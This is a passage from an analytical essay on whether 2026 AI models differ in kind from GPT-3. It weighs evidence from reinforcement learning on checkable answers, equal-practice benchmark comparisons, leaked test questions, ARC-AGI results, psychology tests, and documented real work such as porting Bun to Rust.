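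Training on a test's own examples can also matter more than a model's size. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, point out that RoBERTa, a much smaller model from 2019, scored 84.6 on SuperGLUE after such training, almost 13 points more than GPT-3 scored when given a few examples in its prompt.

### How reinforcement learning on checkable answers works

Reasoning models get additional training on problems whose answers a program can check. The program compares a mathematical answer with the known solution, or runs code against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 if the attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. No person has to write or rate a solution, so developers can use very large numbers of problems.

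In a common version of the method, the model attempts each problem several times, and a formula compares each attempt with the others:

A = (r − average r) / (standard deviation of r),

where r is the reward. Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training procedure then makes the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

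If all eight attempts at a problem fail, there is no difference between them for the model to learn from. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will have a success in fewer than 1% of these groups of eight. The method can easily reinforce solutions that a model already produces some of the time, but it has trouble finding very rare ones.

### The dispute over new ability and greater reliability

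Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that current versions of this training add no fundamentally new reasoning. They compared models before and after it, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts was right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

probability of solving the problem = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

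In a hypothetical test of two problems, an untrained model solves each 5% of the time, while a trained model solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the untrained one 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the untrained model almost always solves both, while the trained model still solves only one.

Something similar happened with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The table shows its scores on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and on the harder Omni-MATH.

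| Amount of reinforcement learning | MATH-500, one attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts | Omni-MATH, one attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 96.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 74.4% | 97.2% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 450 steps | 76.3% | 95.4% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than doubled the scores with one attempt per problem, but with 256 attempts the scores stayed about the same or fell. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 of 30 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

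The evidence that training adds little is stronger than the evidence that it narrows what a model can do. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six different algorithms. When each resulting model had 256 attempts at each Omni-MATH problem, three scored slightly above the base model and three below. Scores clearly declined only with longer training.

Lucky guesses are a possible problem with this method. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On AIME, the base model had at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess almost never passes all the tests. Guessing is unlikely to explain the whole result.

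Wen and colleagues (2025) reply in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They counted an attempt as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning were correct, as judged by a language model. On recent competition problems, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts. This suggests that some of the successes the base model reached only after many attempts were right answers with faulty reasoning, though that depends on how well the judge detects such errors.

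Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, argue that earlier experiments were too short. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It learned to solve some puzzles that the starting model had failed at every attempt. If that result holds more widely, the limit that Yue and colleagues found applies only to brief training on a narrow set of problems. They themselves suggested that longer training, or training in which a model repeatedly acts and gets feedback, might overcome it.

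The dispute is partly about what counts as a new ability. A model that is right once in 256 attempts is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. Reliability also compounds over long tasks. In the earlier ten-step example, if each step were as hard as a typical MATH-500 problem, the untrained model would finish about one task in 40,000, so even 256 attempts would almost never be enough. After 150 training steps, it would finish about one in 19. Training that only makes existing skills more reliable can therefore bring a new kind of task within reach without adding a new mechanism.

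Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from long solutions written by a stronger one, gives a clearer case of added ability. Yue and colleagues tested a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and found that it stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. But because the added ability came from a stronger model, the result does not explain how the first strong reasoning model got it.

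All of these experiments began with base models from 2024 or later. Qwen2.5's training data contained far more mathematics than GPT-3's. A 2024 base model could solve 96% of MATH-500 given 256 attempts at each problem, but this doesn't mean that GPT-3 could have done so, since GPT-3 solved about 5% of MATH problems in one attempt.

### Giving every model the same practice

A newer model may score higher simply because its developers trained it on tasks that resemble the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024). For example, a developer might include many multiple-choice exercises in the training text. This differs from cheating because the model need not see any test questions.

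Their solution was to give every model the same practice before testing it, an approach known as train-before-test. They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and divided them at November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. They then fitted this formula:

score = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

C is the compute used to train the model, and c is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

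Newer models initially led older ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. After every model was trained on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests, or on about 600,000 mathematics problems, the remaining difference was small and could have been due to chance. Older models gained much more from this training than newer ones, and some rose from chance level by tens of points.

In a second experiment, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice to only some of the older models, which created a lead similar to the one newer models had shown. Giving the same practice to all the older models removed the lead.

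On MMLU, much of the newer models' lead came from handling the lettered options. When the researchers left the letters out and compared the probabilities a model gave to the full text of each option, newer models no longer did better. On ARC, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, newer models had no lead until the researchers rewrote the questions with lettered options.

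GPT-3 was tested on MMLU with lettered options, so its score of 43.9% may understate its knowledge. The size of this effect is uncertain because outside researchers would need GPT-3's parameters, which OpenAI never released publicly, to give it the same practice. With practice, MMLU scores also began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations of compute instead of about 10²², so the format is a likely cause of that emergent ability.

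These results are compatible with real progress since GPT-3. The formula compares models trained with equal compute, but frontier models have had far more compute than GPT-3. After practice, models with more compute still scored higher, while the newer models' apparent advantage over older models trained with equal compute disappeared.

The mathematics practice may also have provided more than familiarity with the test. It contained about 200 million tokens, and stronger models had written many of the solutions. That resembles distillation, which can add real ability. The MMLU result is better evidence for familiarity, because a simple change of format removed the lead without any training.

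### Reasoning models after equal practice

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the same idea to reasoning. They wanted to train models without worked solutions, because one small model's score on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on which collection of solutions they trained it on.

The method has two stages. In the first, the model is trained on a single problem with a known answer and learns what form its answers should take. In the second, it attempts each test question many times without the answers, and the training procedure rewards whichever answer it gives most often. This makes the model more reliable when the right answer is the most common one, even if it appears in only 40% of attempts, but reinforces the error when a wrong answer is the most common.

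Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised in mathematics, with its fine-tuned variants. In published scores, the variants led by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel gave all the models the same practice, the gap nearly vanished, and the base model did better than several of the variants. Variants distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, which agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings on distillation.

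Models that practise on the test questions could overfit to them, even without the answers. To check this, Wang and Heckel let models practise on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. Scores on the two halves were almost equal.

The original gap may look too large because the scores before practice came from the papers that introduced the models, which used various test conditions. In the tests after practice, the 3,072-token limit on answers may have lowered the scores of variants that write long solutions, making the later gap look too small.

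The result can also be read in more than one way, because the practice was itself reinforcement learning and may have given the base model much the same training that the variants had received. Still, one known answer was enough to start the process. Nobody showed the base model the other right answers, so it must already have been able to find most of them.

There is good evidence that Qwen models had seen MATH-500 in training, so they may have remembered the answers rather than worked them out. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question and asked for the rest. The model reproduced the missing text exactly for more than half of the questions, while a Llama model from Meta did so for only a few percent. On problems published after Qwen2.5's release, Qwen's success rate at completing the questions fell to almost zero. MATH-500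 scores therefore cannot show how well this model would do on new problems.

Wang and Heckel's test of a different model suggests that memory isn't the whole explanation. They repeated their experiment with a version of Llama-3.2-3B that had extra training on mathematics. Before practice, the base model scored 0.6% on MATH-500 and its fine-tuned variant scored 50.0%. After practice, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, which narrowed the gap from 49 points to 6, so the base model's initial score clearly did not measure its mathematical ability.

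Unfamiliar formats can also hide a model's ability in subjects other than mathematics. Wang and Heckel asked models to diagnose patients from hospital cases. A version of Google's Gemma trained on medical data improved its score from 69% to 86% after practice, and two small Qwen models reached about the same level as doctors.

Outsiders can retrain small open models and compare them with their base models. Such experiments show that familiarity with the tests and reliability can account for a gap of 27 or even 49 points. They cannot show what accounts for the gains of frontier models, whose developers use far more reinforcement learning, often with tools and long tasks, and seldom release the base models.

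Familiarity is also a less plausible explanation for gains on the hardest tests. Knowing how to lay out an answer could raise a weak score on school mathematics, but it would not be enough to solve a research-level problem in FrontierMath. If GPT-3 failed such a test, the cause would probably be a lack of ability. Its low scores on easier tests reflect both inability and unfamiliarity, and nobody can now separate the two.

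### Leaked questions and faulty tests

Scores also mislead if the test questions are in the training text. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used. At least one of the companies' models had reached 80% on 27 of the benchmarks, and 23 of the other 25 dated from 2024 or 2025. Models might do worse on new tests because the questions are harder or because they have not yet leaked into the training text, and the researchers conclude that the cause is generally unknown.

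Outsiders can seldom search a model's training text for leaked test questions. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2024), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, examined ten leading models and found that none had fully disclosed training text. Some methods instead look for indirect signs of a leak, such as a model assigning unusually high probabilities to a test's exact wording. When Fu and colleagues tested three assumptions behind such methods, the results could be no better than guessing.

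Li and Flanigan, in *Task Contamination* (2023), tested models, including the GPT-3 series, on datasets released before and after developers collected each model's training text. The models often did better on the older datasets. Leaks into the training text can thus inflate GPT-3's scores as well as those of its successors, which may make the improvement look smaller than it was.

A leak has to be very large to explain a very large gain. Suppose a model answers every leaked question correctly and gets a share a of the others right. If a share c of the questions leaked, then

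score = c + (1 − c)a.

GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K. If half the questions had leaked into its training data and it had answered all of those correctly, it would still have solved 84% of the rest. For it to have solved only 10% of the unleaked questions, about the level of text-davinci-002 without step-by-step prompting, 91% of the test would have to have leaked.

Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this more directly in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write about a thousand new problems similar in difficulty to those in GSM8K. Some families of open models scored several points lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the original test. The leading models of the time did about as well on both. Leaked test problems therefore inflated some scores but explain little of the rise from GPT-3 to the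 best models on this kind of problem.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) rewrote problems by adding a sentence that sounded relevant but did not affect the answer. Scores fell sharply for all the models they tested, by up to 65%. Having seen the original problem would not make an irrelevant sentence hard to ignore, so the drop suggests fragile reasoning in the models of 2024 more than leaked questions.

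Faulty tests can hide gains as well as inflate them. SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro, both of which OpenAI audited in 2026, give a model a real software project and a description of a fault to repair. Automatic checks then decide whether the repair succeeds. The projects and many of their repairs are public, so a model may have been trained on the solution, which would inflate its score. But a check may also require a detail missing from the description, such as a particular function name. It then rejects correct repairs, so the score can fail to reflect an improvement in programming ability.

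The two faults can also combine. Suppose 10% of the checks make such hidden demands. A perfect programmer who had never seen the original repairs would score about 90%. To reach the 97% reported for SWE-bench Verified in July 2026, a model would have to meet most of those demands, which is much easier if it has seen the repairs. The last few points on such a test would measure memory more than skill, but the earlier rise from 49% to 90% could still mostly reflect skill.

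## Unfamiliar puzzles and psychology tests: how models' reasoning compares with people's

Leaked questions matter less when a test consists of puzzles that are new to everyone who takes it. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed such a test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Some of the boldest claims that newer models differ in kind from GPT-3 are based on results from its three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. Psychologists' tests of reasoning are older, and many are probably discussed in models' training data. But detailed results from people are available for these tests, so researchers can check whether models make the same mistakes.

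### How an ARC puzzle works

Each puzzle, or task, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns every input grid into its output grid, and the solver must find the rule and apply it to a new input. In this small invented example, numbers stand for colours and dots for empty squares.

```
           Example 1      Example 2      Test

Input      . 2 .          3 . .          . . 7
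           . . .          3 . 4          6 . 7
           5 . .          . . .          . . .

Output     . . .          . . .            ?
           . . .          3 . .
           5 2 .          3 . 4
```

Coloured squares fall to the bottom of their column. The answer has an empty top row, a 7 on the right of the middle row, and a 6 and a 7 at the two ends of the bottom row. Real tasks use up to ten colours and grids of up to 30 by 30 squares. The solver must also choose the size of the output grid, and one wrong square makes the whole answer wrong.

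Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at a known task, because developers can raise that skill with enough practice data. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. He therefore made every task different, created most of them by hand, and kept 200 of the 1,000 private. The tasks require no language and assume only a few basic concepts that people have from very early in life, such as counting, symmetry and the idea that an object still exists when something covers it.

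He also acknowledged that many tasks might share the same ideas, which would leave room for shortcuts, and that nobody had shown that ARC scores predict success at anything else. The worry about shortcuts was justified, because programs that simply tried huge numbers of combinations of basic grid operations later solved up to half of the tasks.

### From GPT-3's zero to o3

On ARC-AGI, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 close to 0%, and GPT-4o 5% in 2024, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) by ARC Prize, the non-profit that now runs the test. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on 100 tasks that were not public. With six attempts at each task, o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per task. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 87.5% at about $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports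 that two people who took the private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

The size of GPT-3's input window may explain part of its score of zero. If each square takes one token, a task with grids of the median size needs about 800 of the 2,048 tokens in GPT-3's window. A task made up of 30-by-30 grids needs more than 7,000, so the largest tasks would not have fitted. But most tasks would have, and GPT-4o, which had room for all of them, still failed 95%.

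All-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden, as in the earlier ten-step example. The effect is probably weaker here, because a model that has found the rule tends to get every square right.

### Whether o3 marked a change in kind

In his analysis for ARC Prize, Chollet called o3's result a "genuine breakthrough, marking a qualitative shift in AI capabilities". He thinks of earlier language models as a store of millions of small procedures learned from text. A prompt retrieves the procedure that fits it best, which works well for familiar tasks but badly for new puzzles, because these require the solver to combine known procedures into one it has never used. Chollet suggested that o3 does this by searching through many possible chains of written steps, probably with a second model to judge which are promising. He concluded that no amount of extra computing power would have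 produced the same result from GPT-4.

The scores are good evidence of a break in the trend on this test. They rose by 5 points in four years and then by more than 70 within a year, though o1 scored well above GPT-4o in between. The case that models can now do a new kind of task is also strong, since most ARC tasks could not be solved by any earlier GPT model.

The claim about mechanism is weaker. Chollet said he could only speculate about how o3 works. OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on three quarters of the public practice tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reasoning rather than familiarity with the format.

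An ordinary language model can also do much better than GPT-4o did. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning*, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) used a model with 8 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's size. They trained it on ARC-type tasks and then, for each new puzzle, briefly trained it again on variations of that puzzle's examples. It solved 53% of the public evaluation tasks.

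This result fits part of Chollet's argument, because he had named brief training on the puzzle as another way for a model to adapt. But it counts against the idea that o3's high score required a fundamentally different kind of model, since a network much like GPT-3 could solve many of the tasks once it had a way to adapt to each one.

### Two harder versions

In March 2025, ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2, which has the same format as its predecessor but harder rules. ARC Prize (2025) reported that ordinary language models scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits, although at least two people had solved each task within two attempts. In a public contest that ran until November 2025, 1,455 teams submitted programs, and the best scored 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

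ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grid puzzles with simple turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to try out moves to learn what they do and what the goal is, then plan a way to reach it. The score depends on how few moves the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of moves among those who completed it. At the launch in March 2026, ARC Prize (2026) reported that people scored 100% and the best AI scored 0.26%.

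That 100% means that testers collectively solved every game, but each solved only some of them, so it is not a typical person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but one would expect a score well below 100% under the scoring rule, since about half of those who complete a level need more moves than the median.

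| Version | Launch | Best models at or soon after launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 75.7% (o3, December 2024); 97.5% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Single digits | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | 0.26% | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
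| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | March 2026 | — | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The two harnesses differ in what information a model keeps between moves. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, the model's hidden reasoning remains available from one move to the next, and a summary replaces the oldest parts of a long game. The better memory also made the test cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's run with the Provider Adapter, which scored 99.9%, cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for its Standard run, which scored 62.7%.

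Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning before each move. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even with reasoning set to "none". OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when the same two features raised the score of its older GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Many of the failures in the first months of ARC-AGI-3 therefore came from models not retaining what they had already worked out.

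The headline comparison after Astra's launch was between its 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, the record rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and then 62.7% for Astra. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Fable models had reached around 20%. This is still very rapid progress, but it came in several steps.

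According to ARC Prize's description, the two features added in the Provider Adapter only preserve and condense the model's own earlier work and give no hints about the games. This does not support the criticism, reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, that Astra's best scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. The Provider Adapter is arguably fairer for comparing models with people, because a human player also remembers what she was thinking a moment ago. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

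### What the falls and recoveries show

The best models scored low again on each new version. Deveci and Ataman found the same pattern across the benchmarks they examined, and they take it as a sign that apparent reasoning ability depends more on outside factors, such as test design, than on mastery of reasoning. On this view, high scores on ARC-AGI-1 showed mainly that models had adapted to that test.

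But models score low at launch partly because ARC Prize looks for tasks that people can solve and current models cannot. Suppose a designer invents 100 kinds of puzzle, the best model can solve 90 of them, and the designer builds a test from the other ten. The model will score close to zero, although it can solve most of the kinds the designer invented. The fall in scores therefore shows that gaps remain, but not how large they are.

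The speed at which models recovered is more informative. It took five years from the launch of ARC-AGI-1 for a model to pass 60%. On ARC-AGI-2 it took at most 16 months, and The Decoder already described ARC-AGI-2 as effectively saturated a year after its launch, when ARC-AGI-3 appeared. On ARC-AGI-3 it took just over five months with the Standard harness. This quickening suggests a more general gain. If models had only been learning one puzzle format after another, each new format should have taken them about as long as the last, and the change from grids to games should have taken longer.

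The evidence isn't conclusive, because developers were also trying harder to do well on ARC. The test was obscure in 2020 but prominent by 2025, and companies can build practice puzzles or games that resemble the public examples. Chollet wanted a test on which practice would not raise scores, and o3's training on the practice tasks shows how hard that is to guarantee.

It counts in favour of ARC-AGI-3 that Chollet said in advance what a good result would mean. In April 2026, when the best models scored below 1%, Semafor reported his view that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards general intelligence. ARC Prize had also expected models to need many more moves than people, even in games they solved. But with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize still does not regard Astra as generally intelligent, because the games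 have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life.

### Classic problems from psychology

In a famous problem from the 1980s, people read that Linda is outspoken and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. Most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Binz and Schulz (2023) gave GPT-3 twelve such problems in *Using Cognitive Psychology to Understand GPT-3*, and it made the same mistake. It answered six correctly, and a person might plausibly have given any of its twelve answers. But when Binz and Schulz changed the problems slightly, some of its answers were badly wrong. The original problems are well known, so they were probably in its training data. The model tested was text-davinci-002, from the GPT-3.5 series, so the original 2020 GPT-3 may well have done worse.

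The model's results on new tasks were mixed. It made reasonable choices between gambles described in words, and it earned more than people when choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. But unlike people, it showed no sign of trying the less familiar machine to learn about it, and it failed a task that required reasoning about cause and effect.

Later models soon stopped making the human-like errors. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Large Language Models but Disappeared in ChatGPT* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) tested models on new versions of trick questions that tempt people into a quick, wrong answer. The smallest and oldest models often failed to understand the questions. Larger GPT-3 models fell for the tricks much as people do. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly answered correctly, even when the researchers stopped them from writing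 out intermediate steps.

Models' errors became more human-like as they learned to understand the questions, then less human-like once the models became more accurate than most people. This change in the pattern of failure happened before reasoning models existed.

These problems are of little use for testing 2026 models, because so much text now explains the answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a better recent test of the weakness in exploration, since nobody can do well at its games without trying moves to find out what they do. Astra's low number of moves suggests that it explores efficiently, at least in small games with fixed rules. But the slot machines' payouts are random, so a player has to try each machine several times to learn much about it.

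### The dispute over analogies

Analogies became the most disputed psychology test of GPT-3. In a typical problem, a b c d changes to a b c e, and the test-taker has to change i j k l in the same way. The natural answer is i j k m, because the last letter moves one step along the alphabet.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023) found in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched or outperformed university students on most problems of this kind. It also did well on number patterns modelled on a standard intelligence test. It was worse than the students at matching stories with the same underlying structure, and it failed a practical problem about moving sweets between bowls using a few household objects. Their main results came from text-davinci-003, another GPT-3.5 model.

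Hodel and West (2023) replied that GPT-3 might have learned such letter patterns from its training text. They rearranged the alphabet and found that GPT-3 failed even simple problems. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) added a comparison with people, giving problems with rearranged alphabets to them and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. People still did well, but the scores of all three models fell sharply.

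The original researchers argued in response that the new problems also test counting. A model can recall which letter follows l in the normal alphabet, but in an invented one it has to find the letter's place in a list and count forward from there. Language models of that period were poor at keeping track of positions. When GPT-4 could write and run a short program to do the counting, it solved the problems about as well as people.

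GPT-4 seems to have been able to find the pattern, as Webb and his colleagues claim. But the other side also has a point, because people could count along a short list without a program, and the models failed at this. Hu and Frank found the same problem with demanding test formats.

ARC puzzles are also analogies, since the solver must apply the relationship in one pair of grids to another. The puzzles are new, and the solver has no familiar alphabet to rely on. Claude Opus 5's scores of 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 are therefore strong evidence that the models of 2026 can work with unfamiliar relationships, which the models of 2023 could do only with help.

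### Everyday reasoning

Marcus and Davis (2020) published the best-known early attack on GPT-3, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in *MIT Technology Review*. They had GPT-3 continue short stories about everyday life. In one, a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 wrote that the person was now dead. In another, a dining table is too wide for a doorway, and GPT-3 proposed cutting the door in half with a table saw.

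Marcus and Davis counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers among their 157 examples. They chose the examples to expose weaknesses, so the results don't show how often GPT-3 fails in ordinary use. The format may also have misled the model, because a story that describes a strange mixture and a person too ill to smell it might well end in a poisoning. Douglas Summers-Stay, who ran the tests because OpenAI had not given Marcus and Davis access, compared GPT-3 to an improvising actor who stays in character and does not care whether an answer is right. The table saw error is harder to excuse this way because it would not fit a good story.

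Newer models could easily have seen the original examples in training, so correct answers to them would prove little. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations from the YouTube channel AI Explained, is a better test of current ability because most of its questions are private. Nine people averaged about 84%. GPT-4o scored about 18%, barely above the 17% expected from guessing, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached about 76% in November 2025. The gap between models and people on such questions has become small, though nine people are too few for a precise comparison.

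### An uneven profile

Intelligence tests for people measure several abilities separately, so they can show whether a model's strengths are distributed like a person's. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) began with the Wechsler test, the most widely used intelligence test for adults, which they adapted for six models from 2024. They left out the parts that require drawing or handling objects.

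GPT-4o scored 141 on verbal comprehension, above 99.7% of people, and 58 on reasoning about pictures, below 99% of people. Hardly anyone has such uneven scores. If the two scores correlate at 0.6, which is typical of such tests, people who score 141 on the verbal part average about 125 on the other and almost never score below 90. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were the least uneven of the six models', at 145 and 81.

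The models' verbal and memory scores were so close to the maximum that the test could not show further progress. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues therefore wrote 428 harder questions in nine groups and gave them to six Gemini models released between 2024 and 2026. The table shows six of the nine groups for three of the models.

| Type of question | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
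|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of words, many of them rare | 95.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Reversing a list of digits | 38.9% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Algebra with balance scales, in words | 46.2% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra with balance scales, in pictures | 30.8% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 53.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

The two algebra tests use the same kind of equations, so they best show how much the format matters. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 points higher with words than with pictures. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues stress this gap and suggest that the models' design favours language, but in their own results it shrank to less than 3 points for Gemini 3.0 Flash and zero for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

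They also describe the skill of organising what is in a picture as largely stagnant, which was true until 2025. Since then, the share of wrong answers on the missing-part questions has fallen from 37% to 20%. With 49 questions, the margin of error is more than 10 points in each direction, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Visual patterns and missing parts are still Gemini 3.1 Pro's weakest areas, but the evidence no longer supports the idea that the design of these models sets a fixed limit.

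OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5.4, showed a similarly uneven pattern on the visual questions. The study cannot show how close either company's newest models are to people, because no people answered the new questions. It also could not include GPT-3, which could not process images. A person and a model with the same score may not have the same ability. A person reversing a list of digits has to hold it in memory, while the whole list stays in a model's input throughout. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues warn against assuming that a test measures the same process in people and models.

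### Whether models' failures have become more like people's

Failures on short written problems have become rarer and harder to find. GPT-3 failed nearly half of Marcus and Davis's examples and all of ARC-AGI-1, while the best models of 2026 fail only a few per cent of ARC-AGI-1 tasks. In 2020, Marcus and Davis needed only a text box to find failures. By 2026, ARC Prize had to switch from puzzles to games to get scores close to zero, and scores stayed that low for only a few months.

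There is much less evidence that the remaining failures resemble people's. Even with 1,024 attempts at each public ARC-AGI-1 task, o3 failed to solve about 9% of the tasks, which ARC Prize described as straightforward for people. A person who can solve the hardest ARC tasks would hardly ever fail the easy ones. The errors that older models shared with people, such as the mistake on the Linda problem, have largely disappeared.

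Models can also succeed in a different way from people. People see an ARC-AGI-3 game as a coloured picture, whereas models receive each frame as text. Astra invented a compact notation to keep track of the games, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for a planned move. People who play such a game for a few minutes rarely do this. The games were meant to require the same basic knowledge from people and models, but Astra seems to have turned them into the kind of symbolic problem that language models are best at.

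Models' abilities have nevertheless become more even. In 2024, models scored exceptionally well on verbal tests but lower than almost everyone on picture tests. By 2026, one model did equally well on the same algebra in words and in pictures. This is closer to a human pattern, though we can infer little from it about how the model solves the problems.

The pattern of success and failure has therefore changed since GPT-3, which supports a qualitative difference in the fourth sense, but the changes have not all been in one direction. Most of these studies publish only total scores for people and models. ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to the task-by-task comparison that the question requires, because ARC Prize has move counts for both people and models on every level. ARC Prize found that models tend either to miss how a game works or, once they grasp it, to play about as efficiently as people. It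 had expected models to solve the games but need far more trial and error.

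## Observation of real work: what models were used for in 2020 and in 2026

Paid work is often less well defined than ARC-AGI-3's games. A job may last for days, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough. Documented cases of real work can therefore show whether models with higher test scores can do new kinds of task. Interpreting a case requires knowing how much people helped, what the work cost and who checked it.

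### Products built on GPT-3

In March 2021, OpenAI counted more than 300 applications that used GPT-3. Viable summarised customer feedback for companies, Algolia answered questions typed into a website's search box, and Fable Studio generated dialogue for virtual characters. In each case, the model turned one piece of text into another, and people or ordinary software did all the other work.

GPT-3 could also write small pieces of code. In July 2020, the developer Sharif Shameem showed it turning a description of a web page into layout code. But he chose which requests to show, and the GPT models that Chen and colleagues tested a year later solved almost none of the short problems in HumanEval.

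Few programmers used such models in their daily work. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, in April 2021. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), he calls that first year of work "pre-LLM", although GPT-3 was already available. The first widely adopted coding assistant based on a language model was GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as the programmer typed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) dates Copilot to June 2022.

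### Porting Bun in eleven days

By 2026, Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers have to release memory themselves. Mistakes in releasing it had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026, Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate the whole program into Rust.

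He first spent about three hours working out with the model how to translate common patterns, then tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the code but not the reasoning behind it.

None of the new code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided up and fixed before turning to Bun's failing tests. Eleven days after the start, the Rust version passed the full test suite on Windows, macOS and Linux.

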